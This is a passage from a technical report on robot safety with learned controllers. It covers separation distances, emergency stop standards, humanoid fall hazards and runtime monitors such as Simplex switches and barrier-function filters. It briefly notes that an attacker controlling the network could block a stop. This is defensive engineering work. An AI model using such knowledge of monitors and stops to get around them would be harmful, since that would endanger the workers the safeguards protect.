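S is the separation distance in millimetres, and K is the speed at which the person approaches. T is the time from when a beam is interrupted until the arm stops. C is the distance a hand can travel through the curtain before a beam detects it. For a fine-meshed curtain, C is 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the diameter in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

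Suppose the arm stops in 0.3 seconds, the curtain detects objects of 30 millimetres and the worker approaches at 1,600 millimetres per second:

C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm

S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The figure of 1,600 millimetres per second is a walking speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2,000 for hands and arms. If that speed produces a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 but must keep the distance at 500 millimetres or more. Here the higher speed gives 728 millimetres, so the result of 608 is allowed. If worn brakes lengthened the stop to 0.4 seconds, the curtain would have to move back another 160 millimetres.

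The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), splits C into more detailed allowances. One covers reaching through, over or under the detection zone, and another covers factors such as measurement error. The distance in the example is still 608 millimetres if nobody can reach around the curtain and no other allowance applies. Sensors that monitor a volume of space need more room. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, shows this for a robot with the same stopping time.

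| Sensor | Smallest object detected | Approach during stop | Allowance for reach | Other allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 30 mm | 480 mm | 128 mm | 0 | 608 mm |
| 3D camera or scanner | 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 3D camera or scanner | 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |

The distance jumps in the last row because a sensor that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more can miss an arm, so the designer has to allow for a whole outstretched arm instead of a forearm.

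The formula works for a learned controller because it doesn't depend on the arm's task, but the designer has to choose cautious inputs. A programmed arm may never enter part of the space it can reach, but a learned controller could send it there, so the danger zone has to include everywhere the arm can reach unless a separate safety function restricts where it can move. T has to be the longest stopping time at any speed and load the controller could command.

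The standard assumes that people walk, and it does not cover running, jumping or falling. It applies only to people aged 14 and over. A robot that travels can move toward the person while stopping, and the 2024 edition adds a term for this movement.

### What the rules require of an emergency stop

The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). The European Union's legal text is section 1.2.4 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive. The standard and this section agree closely.

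| Matter | ISO 13850 | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Works at all times and overrides all other functions in every mode | Works at all times, whatever the operating mode |
| Latching | The stop command holds until a person resets it | The device stays engaged and holds the command until a person releases it |
| Release | The reset must not start the machine | Release only permits a restart |
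| Side effects | Stops dangerous movement without creating additional hazards | Stops the dangerous process as quickly as possible without additional risks |
| Role | Complements safeguards and must not replace them | Backs up other safeguards and must not replace them |

IEC 60204-1 contains the electrical requirements for carrying out the stop. It shares the rule against automatic restart, as Ding and colleagues note.

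ISO 13850 also requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The decision to press the button must not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a robot arm swing toward a colleague should not have to wonder whether stopping it will make it drop the casting it is holding. The designer has to address that risk in advance, for instance by keeping a magnetic gripper powered during the stop.

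Under both ISO and IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must be stop category 0 or 1. ISO leaves the choice between them to the risk assessment. Category 2 is excluded because the motors stay powered, so standstill would depend on the controls continuing to work. Section 1.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation doesn't name any categories. It allows a stop that keeps the power on for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the standstill, but this is separate from the emergency stop.

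Two provisions of the regulation could matter for unusual robots. The first allows the emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as opening a gripper that has closed on a hand. The second exempts a machine from needing an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk requires. A maker who relies on this exemption must still control the risk another way.

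### Whether a person can press the button in time

The light curtain responds within milliseconds, but an emergency stop begins only after a worker has noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the button. To shorten this delay, the regulation requires controls that people can operate "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". It also allows an emergency stop inside a danger zone, where it forbids most other controls.

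A person with a finger already on a key takes roughly a quarter of a second to press it when a light comes on. In that time, a gripper moving at 2 metres per second travels half a metre. A worker who is looking at a casting and has to reach for the emergency stop button will take longer.

Suppose the worker needs one second in total to press the button, the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the gripper starts half a metre from the worker's head. At 250 millimetres per second, the limit for the small Class I robots, the gripper travels at most 325 millimetres and stops short of the worker. At 2 metres per second, it hits the worker long before they can press the button. The button reliably prevents contact only at speeds below about 385 millimetres per second. A surprised worker may well take longer than the assumed one second.

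On a fast arm, the emergency stop button mostly limits harm that has already begun. It can end a clamping movement or prevent a second blow. The rules therefore treat the emergency stop as a backup and rely on a light curtain, a fence or a speed limit to prevent the first contact.

A learned controller makes it harder for a worker to judge when to press the emergency stop. A programmed arm repeats the same path all day, so the worker can easily notice a departure from it. A learned controller may vary the path from one casting to the next, and most odd movements are harmless. A worker who stopped the arm at every odd movement would get little done, but waiting to see what happens uses up the time in which the button could help.

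The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this. Its requirements for designers include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour or logic is produced by learning, which the regulation calls "self-evolving", must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. For example, if the arm showed its next target with a projected light, the worker could notice a mistake before the arm moved.

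Stopping the robot also doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the arm has put a lithium power bank into a pot of water, as in the RoboHarm tests, cutting the motor power leaves the battery in the water.

### Wireless and wearable stops

A stop button on the wall is little use to someone on the far side of a large hall. Workers can instead carry a wireless button on a handheld control, belt or wrist strap. This saves the time needed to reach a fixed button, but the worker still has to notice the danger and decide to act.

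Safety radio systems let a robot run only while it receives regular valid messages, because a radio link can fail without warning. If the robot instead waited for a stop message, it would keep moving when the transmitter's battery died. PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages, gives each message a sequence number and a checksum so that the receiver can detect lost or corrupted data. A watchdog timer triggers the stop if no valid message arrives in time. The Machinery Regulation does not prescribe a method, but it requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

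Ding and colleagues tried this on a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved cubes in a partly enclosed cell. They broke the connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the network cable or stopping the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. The trials show that the mechanism works, but there were too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even with a true failure rate of 22 percent, twelve successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

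The watchdog also adds to the separation distance. Messages in the cell typically took 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the timer allowed up to 192. The distance calculation has to use the longer time, in which a walking person covers 307 millimetres. A shorter timer would save space, but brief radio interference would stop the robot more often.

A worker may also pick up a portable stop button paired with another robot, press it, and see the robot in front of them keep moving. ISO 13850 therefore requires that people can tell which machines each device stops. In a fleet of identical robots, a portable button could flash a light on the robot it stops.

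### Keeping the stop independent of the learned controller

A robot maker could leave out the contactors and send the button's signal to the learned controller along with the camera image and the instruction. The network would then bring the arm to rest, perhaps after setting the casting down. Existing rules weigh against this design, although they don't mention learned software. ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override all other functions, and the Machinery Regulation prohibits anything that prevents a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. A network that has to compute its response to the button could get it wrong and fail to stop the arm.

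The design would also make the failure rate of the whole chain unknown. The Siemens figures can be added because each part has a known failure rate, but no comparable figure exists for how often a neural network fails to act on a stop signal. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in a million presses, engineers would need about three million presses without a failure, in conditions that match real use. They might have to repeat the tests after every update.

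The strongest reason to keep the emergency stop independent of the network is common-cause failure, where one fault affects both the robot's control and its emergency stop. People press the button when the controller has already made a mistake. If the network has mistaken a grey glove for a casting, the same error could affect how it responds to the stop, for example by making it complete the grip before halting. An attacker who controlled the network could also cause a dangerous movement and block the stop. In either case, contactors outside the network's control cut the power.

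Cutting power abruptly can itself do harm, and a learned controller could find a gentler way to stop. A category 1 stop allows for this by giving the controller a fixed time to slow the arm and set down its load. A separate timer then opens the contactors to cut the power, whatever the controller has done. The designer has to assume that the controller does nothing useful in that time, so an extra half-second adds 800 millimetres to the distance required between the robot and a person approaching at walking speed.

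A standard could require that the stop device cut motor power without relying on any learned component, and that no output of a learned controller can delay or block the stop beyond a fixed time. ISO began a periodic review of ISO 13850 in October 2025, which gives the committee a chance to add such a clause. The learned controller could still trigger extra stops. Ding and colleagues similarly used an obstacle stop based on the robot's laser sensor as an additional safeguard, but left it out of the safety calculation because nobody had established its reliability or independence.

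An independent stop adds expense and takes up space because the robot needs a second controller, separate wiring and separate switches. Independence also means that the stop works the same way in every situation. The safety controller halts the arm whether it detects a dangling sleeve or a head, and each false stop interrupts production. DGUV warns that frequent unwanted triggering gives workers an incentive to tamper with the safeguard. For a bolted-down arm, the protection is worth these drawbacks because cutting the power leaves the arm at rest.

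The humanoid in the wireless trials shows the limits of this solution. The team deliberately left out the contactors, because a walking robot falls when it loses power. The light curtain, button and safety controller were conventional certified parts, but the stop message went to an ordinary computer on the robot, which told the balancing software to halt. Neither the computer nor the software had an established failure rate.

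## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

When a robot arm bolted to the floor stops, brakes hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot falls without power because its motors have to correct its balance many times a second, even when it appears to stand still. Its safe state is therefore a posture that its sensors, software and motors have to maintain for as long as the stop lasts.

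Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine becomes harmless when its power and controls fail, and the usual methods of grading a stop rely on that. Two contactors can reach PL e, the highest performance level, because they only have to open to cut the power, but on a walking robot cutting the power causes the fall.

Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because a humanoid frozen in mid-stride can still fall over. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

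### How dangerous a fall is

The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller. If such a robot topples with its joints locked, like a pole, it releases about 530 joules and its head hits the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, 28 times the speed limit for a small Class I robot. A robot whose joints go limp crumples and probably lands more slowly, but its weight can still pin down a child or an older person.

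Walking at 1 metre per second adds only about 33 joules to this energy, so a humanoid that falls from a standstill is almost as dangerous as one that falls while walking.

Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a visitor breaks a light curtain while a colleague is standing beside the robot, cutting the power needlessly endangers the colleague. But if the robot is pressing someone against a shelf, leaving the motors on may be worse than cutting the power. The Unitree H1 that thrashed at REK in 2025 was hanging from a support, so cutting its power would have ended the movement without a fall.

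A balancing robot therefore needs both a controlled stop and a way to cut the power. The safety system has to select between them, rather than the person pressing the emergency stop button, because ISO 13850 requires that people can press it without considering the consequences. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to detect whether the robot is supporting itself.

The button's position is also a problem. Someone who reaches for a button on a humanoid's chest is standing where the robot may fall, and Prather and Keller note that people must be able to touch the robot safely when they need the button.

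### Why a harder stop can cause a fall

Braking a robot arm harder shortens its movement, which usually reduces the danger. But Ding and colleagues point out that stopping a humanoid abruptly can disturb its balance more than its software can correct. The designer therefore has to find the shortest stop that keeps the robot upright.

The limit depends on the capture point, the place on the floor where a robot must put its foot to come to rest above it. A simple model treats the robot as a single weight on a light leg, moving at a constant height:

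capture point = *x* + *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

Here *x* is the position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* is its forward speed, *h* is its height above the floor and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the square root is 0.3 seconds, so at 1 metre per second the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass.

With both feet on the floor, the robot can push against it anywhere beneath or between them. If the front foot reaches 35 centimetres ahead of the robot's centre of mass, the capture point lies within the supported area, and the robot can stop without another step.

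In mid-step, the robot has only one foot on the floor, and that foot may extend only 12 centimetres ahead. The robot can stop on that foot at speeds up to about 0.4 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it must put the other foot down at or beyond the capture point before it can stop. If the controller froze the swinging leg as soon as the stop command arrived, the robot would fall forward.

As long as the robot pushes against the same spot on the floor, the distance from that spot to the capture point doubles about every 0.2 seconds. If the robot delays, the step needed to stop the fall can soon be too long for it to take.

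The stopping time therefore depends on when in the walking cycle the command arrives. Ding and colleagues conclude that the separation distance must be based on the slowest case, a stop in mid-step.

### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built the cell for their wireless trials to find out how much of a humanoid's stop they could grade with existing methods. The Unitree G1 walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and setting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor enclosed most of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

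Engineers can use established methods to calculate failure rates for the certified parts of the chain, from the light curtain to the wireless stop message, but not for the last part, which is the robot's ordinary onboard computer and walking software.

The Siemens reference design has two contactors with a known failure rate in that position. Nobody has established how often the G1's reaction fails, what share of its faults it detects or what it does when a fault occurs. The whole chain therefore has no performance level, however reliable the light curtain is.

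The team did measure or specify how long each step takes:

| Step | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | Data sheet | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | Setting | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller evaluates it | Measurement | 15–40 ms |
| Stop message crosses the wireless link | Measurement | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | Measurement | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | Measurement from video | 300–1,000 ms |
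| Total | | 365–1,120 ms |

The mechanical stop takes almost 90 percent of the longest total time, so faster electronics would barely shorten it. The paper rounds this total to 1.1 seconds and calls it the worst case, but the total would be about 1.27 seconds if the wireless message took the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows.

The separation formula converts these times into distances. A person walking at 1,600 millimetres per second covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, before any allowance for reach. That is more than the cell's 1.5-metre depth, so the light curtain would have to stand outside the cell. With the full watchdog time, the distance grows to just over 2 metres.

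The robot can also walk toward the person. At half a metre per second, it could add up to 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds. To address this, the team restricted the robot's speed and the points it walked between.

### What happened when the connection failed

On a conventional machine, losing the safety signal cuts the power, but a legged robot can fall if this happens. An early version of Digit, a warehouse humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility Robotics later put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop for lost connections.

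Ding and colleagues cut the connection to the G1 by four methods, three times each, and the robot stopped on its feet in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The longest stop took slightly more than 1.2 seconds, the sum of the watchdog limit, the message reception time and the slowest measured mechanical stop. The mechanical stop may therefore sometimes take longer than one second.

The team left several measurements to a follow-up study, including the stopping distance at different speeds, the frequency of false stops and the effect of lost radio messages. It has also yet to calculate the failure rates of the cell's own sensors and controller. The tests provide little evidence about robots carrying heavy loads, because the cube was very light. A box held in front of the body moves the centre of mass forward, and the capture point moves with it.

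The greatest uncertainty is what happens when the balancing software fails. It may fail because a sensor drops out, a motor reaches its maximum force or someone pushes the robot too hard. If it fails during a stop, the robot loses the software that should be keeping it safe.

### Category 1 or category 2

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to a category 1 stop, which ends with the removal of power, but they say they have not verified whether or when the G1's power goes off. Category 2 fits better, because the robot stands under power until someone resets the system.

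ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 exclude category 2 for an emergency stop, so an emergency stop button that leaves the robot standing under power indefinitely does not meet them. The protective stop triggered by the light curtain could still be category 2, provided another safety function monitors the standstill.

That monitoring is difficult on a balancing robot. An arm at standstill should not move at all, so a monitor can cut the power as soon as a joint turns. A standing humanoid sways slightly and may have to take a step if someone bumps into it. Cutting the power at the first step would make the robot fall, but allowing steps could let it walk into a person.

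Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its Digit robot in 2025. The power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard safety controller provides functions graded PL d. That grade does not show how reliably the robot keeps its balance while it stops.

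A true category 1 stop needs a final posture in which the robot is stable without power, such as sitting. It also needs a rule for when to cut the power. An independent timer like the one used for robot arms would make a humanoid fall if it cut the power before the robot sat down. If the system instead waits for confirmation that the robot is seated, a faulty controller that never seats the robot can keep the motors running.

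The timer is the better choice if the designer can keep people out of the robot's fall area until the time is up, because it guarantees that the power eventually goes off. The designer would set it to the longest descent time found in testing, plus a margin.

### What EU law requires

The general section on stopping in the European Union's Machinery Regulation (section 1.2.4) requires a machine to cut the energy supply to the motors concerned after a normal stop. The motors may stay powered during a monitored stop only "for operational reasons". A maker could argue that keeping the robot upright is such a reason, though the regulation does not define the term.

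Section 3.3.3, which covers machines that move around, exempts travel: "Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function." This makes sense for a vehicle, which needs brakes to stop safely and gains little from just switching off its engine. But a humanoid uses the same legs to travel and to hold itself up while it works with its arms.

On a narrow reading, the exemption covers the legs only while the robot is walking. When the robot stands at a workbench, section 1.2.4 applies again, and the maker can keep the legs powered only under the exception for operational reasons. On a broad reading, the leg motors serve the travelling function even when the robot is standing still, so the duty to cut their energy never applies. The wording supports the narrow reading slightly better, because it exempts a function rather than a set of motors.

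Under either reading, the maker must address falls. Section 3.3.3 separately requires self-propelled machines to slow down, stop and stay immobile safely at every permitted load and speed and on every permitted surface and slope. Where safety requires it, the machine also needs a parking device to keep it still. For a humanoid, the nearest equivalent would be a seated posture with locked joints.

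Section 1.2.4 still applies to the arms on both readings, so their emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Some humanoids swing their arms to stay upright, so stopping the arms could make them lose their balance. Another section forbids any part of the machine, or any object it is holding, to fall, so a maker cannot make the arms go limp if the robot would then drop a box it is carrying.

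If the state of the art makes one of the regulation's objectives unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. The instructions must also state the conditions in which the machine is stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns. A humanoid's instructions would therefore have to explain what happens when the battery fails mid-step.

### Ways to reduce the danger

A robot that is sitting or kneeling can lose power without toppling. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a new Digit robot designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When it detects people, it can avoid them, stop or sit down. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

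The descent still depends on working motors and balance software, so it cannot help if these have already failed. It also takes time, and a descending knee can crush a foot. But the robot has to balance only until it is sitting, rather than for the whole stop.

When a robot cannot avoid falling, it may be able to fall in a way that does less harm. Engineers have developed falling motions that soften the impact, although some are meant to protect the robot rather than the people around it. Prather and Keller suggest a posture from which the robot would fall away from a nearby person, but this would not work if people were standing on both sides. Airbags and soft coverings would soften a blow without relying on the balance software, but a 66-kilogram robot could still injure someone.

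A fall zone keeps people out of reach of a falling robot. Prather and Keller illustrate this with a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended according to its direction and speed. For the average humanoid, the circle alone, without the extension, covers 8.3 square metres, almost twice the area of the Siemens cell. Assuming a response time of 1.1 seconds, the robot must detect a walking person about 3.4 metres away to come to rest before that person enters the circle. Such distances are workable in an open hall, but in an ordinary warehouse aisle nobody could pass the robot, which defeats much of the purpose of building a machine for human workplaces.

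A slower robot is more likely to stop successfully. Halving the speed halves the distance between the centre of mass and the capture point, so the robot can stop on one foot more often. But a slow robot falls almost as hard as a fast one, because most of the energy of the fall comes from the robot's height.

Milder responses can also reduce the number of abrupt full stops, which would give robots fewer chances to fall. Bivans proposes that robots slow down, change their route or pause when a zone gets crowded, based on their surroundings and their own stability. But this would depend on software judging the situation correctly, and the robot would still need a dependable last resort for when the software is wrong. The learned monitor in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which predicts whether a robot can still stop safely, raises the same difficulty.

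Safety-rated onboard computers would address one weakness in the Siemens cell. NVIDIA (2026) offers a platform for this, Halos for Robotics, and names Agility as the first company to use parts of it. Agility runs its person detection on NVIDIA's hardware. A safety-rated computer can detect its own faults and reliably execute a stop command. But it cannot make up for a poor balancing program, and a robot with a broken knee motor can fall even if every computer works.

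The most dependable remedy is to use a robot that does not need to balance. A humanoid upper body on a broad, heavy wheeled base can brake and lose power without toppling, so the established methods of grading a stop apply again. The base needs more floor space and cannot climb stairs, and the robot can still tip if it lifts too heavy a load too far out. These drawbacks are often minor in a factory with level floors, and a maker who chooses legs there should have to explain why the task needs them. ISO 12100 supports this because it puts removing a hazard by design before using any protective device.

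Where legs are necessary, an overhead gantry can catch the robot in the most hazardous areas, but it limits where the robot can go. The balance controller must also switch off if the robot's feet leave the ground, as the H1 at REK showed.

Every Digit that Agility Robotics deployed before the new model worked behind physical barriers, even though the robots had an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop. The company acknowledges that these features were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby.

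### What a standard for balancing robots could require

The IEEE study group found that existing standards barely cover balance. The only standard it found that does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1, considers tipping only as a result of heavy or badly placed loads. Prather and Keller doubt that performance levels alone can grade balance. A failure rate per hour suits a relay that wears out, but whether a robot recovers from a push depends on the strength of the push, the floor and the position of its feet. They recommend adding the kind of analysis that car makers use for hazards that arise without a fault.

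The group proposes that IEEE and ASTM International, a standards body known for test methods, first develop ways to measure stability. The proposed tests have a robot stand while someone pushes it, walk over uneven ground, carry loads, handle objects, interact with a person and recover from a fall. ISO and IEC would then set the minimum results for safe use, which could be stricter for robots in public places than for those in closed factories.

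Tests cannot cover every combination of task, load and floor, so a robot that passes them may still be unsafe elsewhere. Prather and Keller therefore want standards to cover the controller as well, for example by requiring it to predict its stability for a set time ahead and avoid movements from which it could not recover. This requirement would be hard to meet with a learned balance controller, because its developers cannot easily show that its predictions hold in untested situations.

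ISO has published the scope of its draft standard for balancing robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, but not the requirements. The draft is meant to cover all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, on floors of varying height. The scope excludes hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt the result as a European standard, according to its project page for *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. If the European Commission then cites that standard, a maker could gain a presumption of conformity from it.

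The committee intends to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, according to Novanta. Manufacturers could make the robot sit down, give it a wheeled base or use a method that nobody has invented yet. The study group wants more specific requirements, because it considers phrases such as "fit for the safety goal" too vague for humanoids.

The standard could satisfy both by requiring a measurable outcome. A stop command would have to bring the robot to a posture that is stable without power, from any point in its walking cycle and with any permitted load. The manufacturer would have to state the longest time this takes, the probability that it fails and the area the robot could fall into if it does. An integrator could then calculate where people may stand, much as with a robot arm. The probability of failure would be the hardest figure to supply, since no one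 has yet established it even for a small humanoid carrying a one-inch cube.

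## Limits and monitors around a learned controller

An emergency stop ends a dangerous movement after it has begun, but a simple layer between the learned controller and the motors can prevent many such movements from starting. This layer passes on the controller's commands while they stay within set limits. Otherwise it stops the robot, switches to another controller or corrects the command. Engineers call the layer "trusted" because they can check its few rules one by one, and they call the learned controller "untrusted" only because nobody has established how reliable it is.

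The safety argument then depends on the simple layer, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the billions of parameters in the network. Aviation already has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was written with drones in mind, especially those with software that normal certification methods cannot handle. In robotics, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an architecture that Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed for Hitachi to integrate AI-based controllers safely into industrial robots.

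### Fixed limits on speed, force and space

Suppose the arm beside the inspection bench may not move its gripper faster than 250 millimetres per second or past an imaginary wall in front of the bench. Sensors measure the joint angles. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the network, uses them to calculate the gripper's position and speed many times a second. If the gripper moves too fast or crosses the wall, the safety controller triggers a protective stop. A force limit works the same way, using torque sensors or measurements of motor current.

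The arm keeps moving while it brakes, so the imaginary wall has to stand some way in front of the bench. If the arm can travel 150 millimetres during a stop, the wall must be at least 150 millimetres from anywhere a worker's hands might be.

Fixed limits need no information about people or the task, so they still hold when a network mistakes a grey glove for a casting. But they have to be set for the most dangerous moment of the shift. At 250 millimetres per second, the arm takes eight seconds to carry a casting two metres, even when nobody is nearby. At 2 metres per second, it would take one second. Designers can recover some of this time by letting the speed limit rise with the distance to the nearest person, but the trusted layer then has to measure that distance.

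### Braking distance and sensor errors

Consider a wheeled robot that drives toward a person who is standing still. The trusted layer has to start braking at this distance:

distance = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the deceleration and *m* is a safety margin. For a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres, the result is:

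distance = 1 × 0.1 + 1²/(2 × 2) + 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.55 m

At twice the speed, the distance grows to 1.4 metres. It also grows if the person moves toward the robot. The slower robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres, so the robot would have to start braking when the person is 1.51 metres away.

The calculation assumes that the sensor measures the distance correctly. The table shows what happens in the stationary-person case if the sensor overestimates the distance.

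| Sensor reads too far by | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.55 m | Robot stops 0.2 m away |
| 0.1 m | 0.45 m | Robot stops 0.1 m away |
| 0.2 m | 0.35 m | Robot stops just as it touches the person |
| 0.3 m | 0.25 m | Robot hits the person at 0.63 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.15 m | Robot hits the person at 0.89 m/s |

The margin covers the first 0.2 metres of error. Beyond that, the impact speed rises steeply, because a braking robot loses most of its speed in the last few centimetres. The designer therefore has to add the largest credible sensor error to the braking distance. An error in the other direction only makes the robot brake too early, which wastes time but injures nobody.

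### The Simplex architecture

A robot that stops at every limit may get little work done, and a balancing robot may fall if it stops. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead switches to a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned controller runs the robot most of the time, and the second controller takes over when the robot nears an unsafe state.

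ASTM's standard divides the trusted layer into four parts. In the wheeled robot, an input manager would first discard impossible sensor values and check whether independent measurements agree, for example whether the distance to a wall shrinks as fast as the wheel speed implies. A safety monitor would then compare the robot's state with a threshold. If the robot crossed it, a switch would disconnect the learned controller and connect a recovery function, which might brake, back away or make the robot sit down.

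The threshold has to lie well before the boundary the robot must never cross. In the braking example, the boundary is 0.2 metres from the person and the threshold is at 0.55 metres. The recovery function needs the 0.35 metres between them. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery, and counts any crossing of the boundary as a system failure.

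The standard also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

protected situations = (situations the monitors cover) ∩ (situations the recovery functions cover)

The symbol ∩ means that a situation must be in both groups. If the monitor can detect a person on a ramp but engineers have verified the brakes only on level floors, driving on the ramp is not a protected situation, and the designer must keep the robot off the ramp.

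If the learned controller still steers toward the person when it regains control, the robot may lurch back and forth as control keeps switching at the threshold. ASTM recommends that designers prevent this "chattering". They could, for instance, return control only once the person is a full metre away.

The US Air Force uses such a system in its F-16 fighters, where the untrusted component is the pilot. A disoriented or unconscious pilot may fly into the ground, so a monitor tracks the aircraft's path and an autopilot takes over just before a crash becomes unavoidable. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The example supports the design, but it involves fixed, mapped terrain, whereas a factory robot has to avoid workers who move around.

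Developers can update the learned controller without repeating most of the approval, because the safety argument concerns the other parts. This helps robot makers who retrain the network every few months. But ASTM warns against using the design to make up for a poor controller. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. No robot standard requires it, but robot makers can follow it voluntarily.

### Safety filters

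A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller's command entirely, even if a slight correction would be enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the network produced. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger. The filter accepts a command only if it meets this condition:

ḣ(*x*,*u*) ≥ −α·*h*(*x*)

- *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds.
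- *u* is the command to the motors.
- *h*(*x*) is the barrier function. The designer chooses it so that it is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.
- ḣ(*x*,*u*) is the rate at which *h* changes if the robot carries out command *u* in state *x*.
- α is a positive number, chosen by the designer, that sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit.

The condition allows a fast approach when the robot is far from the limit and *h* is large, and a slower one as *h* shrinks. If the robot always approaches as fast as the condition allows, *h* falls as *h*(0)·e^(−α*t*), where *h*(0) is its starting value and *t* is now the time since the start. This expression approaches zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

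In the example of the wheeled robot, the designer could set *h* to the distance from the person minus 0.3 metres. This includes the 0.2-metre margin and the 0.1 metres that the robot can travel during the delay. If the command sets the robot's speed *v* and the person stands still, *h* falls at the rate *v*. With α at 2 per second, the condition becomes:

*v* ≤ 2 × (distance − 0.3)

The robot may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 0.8 metres away, at half that speed when it is 0.55 metres away, and not at all at 0.3 metres. It begins to slow earlier than in the braking example but never has to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. A larger α would let it keep its speed for longer, but an α of 4 per second would require twice the deceleration the brakes can deliver.

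In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the network's that meets the condition. For example, when the robot is 0.55 metres from the person, the network might command it to move toward them at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The filter halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can curve around the person and continue its task.

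Many robots take commands for acceleration or force rather than speed. For these robots, the barrier function must include the braking distance, because a fast robot can be unable to stop in time even when it is still far away. A suitable function would be the distance minus the three terms of the braking formula. At a speed of 1 metre per second, this function is zero at 0.55 metres.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to the designer's model of the robot. If a heavy load halves the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, a robot that starts braking 0.55 metres from the person hits them at about 0.3 metres per second. A camera may not reveal the problem because, as Gao and colleagues note, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. The designer has to assume the heaviest permitted load or measure the load with a trusted sensor.

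### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes and low confidence

A neural network produces a movement for every image it receives, even one unlike anything in its training data, so some runtime monitors check for signs that the learned controller's output is unreliable. One method compares the numbers that the network computes from the current image with those it computed from the training images, and treats a large difference as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. Another method is for controllers that plan the next second of movement several times a second, so that consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts conflict, the network is probably switching between different courses of action.

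Different signals detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combined two on real robots. One worked well when a robot made rapid, jerky movements in an unfamiliar scene. The other was better at detecting when a robot endlessly repeated a failed action or made a default movement that did not suit the scene. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

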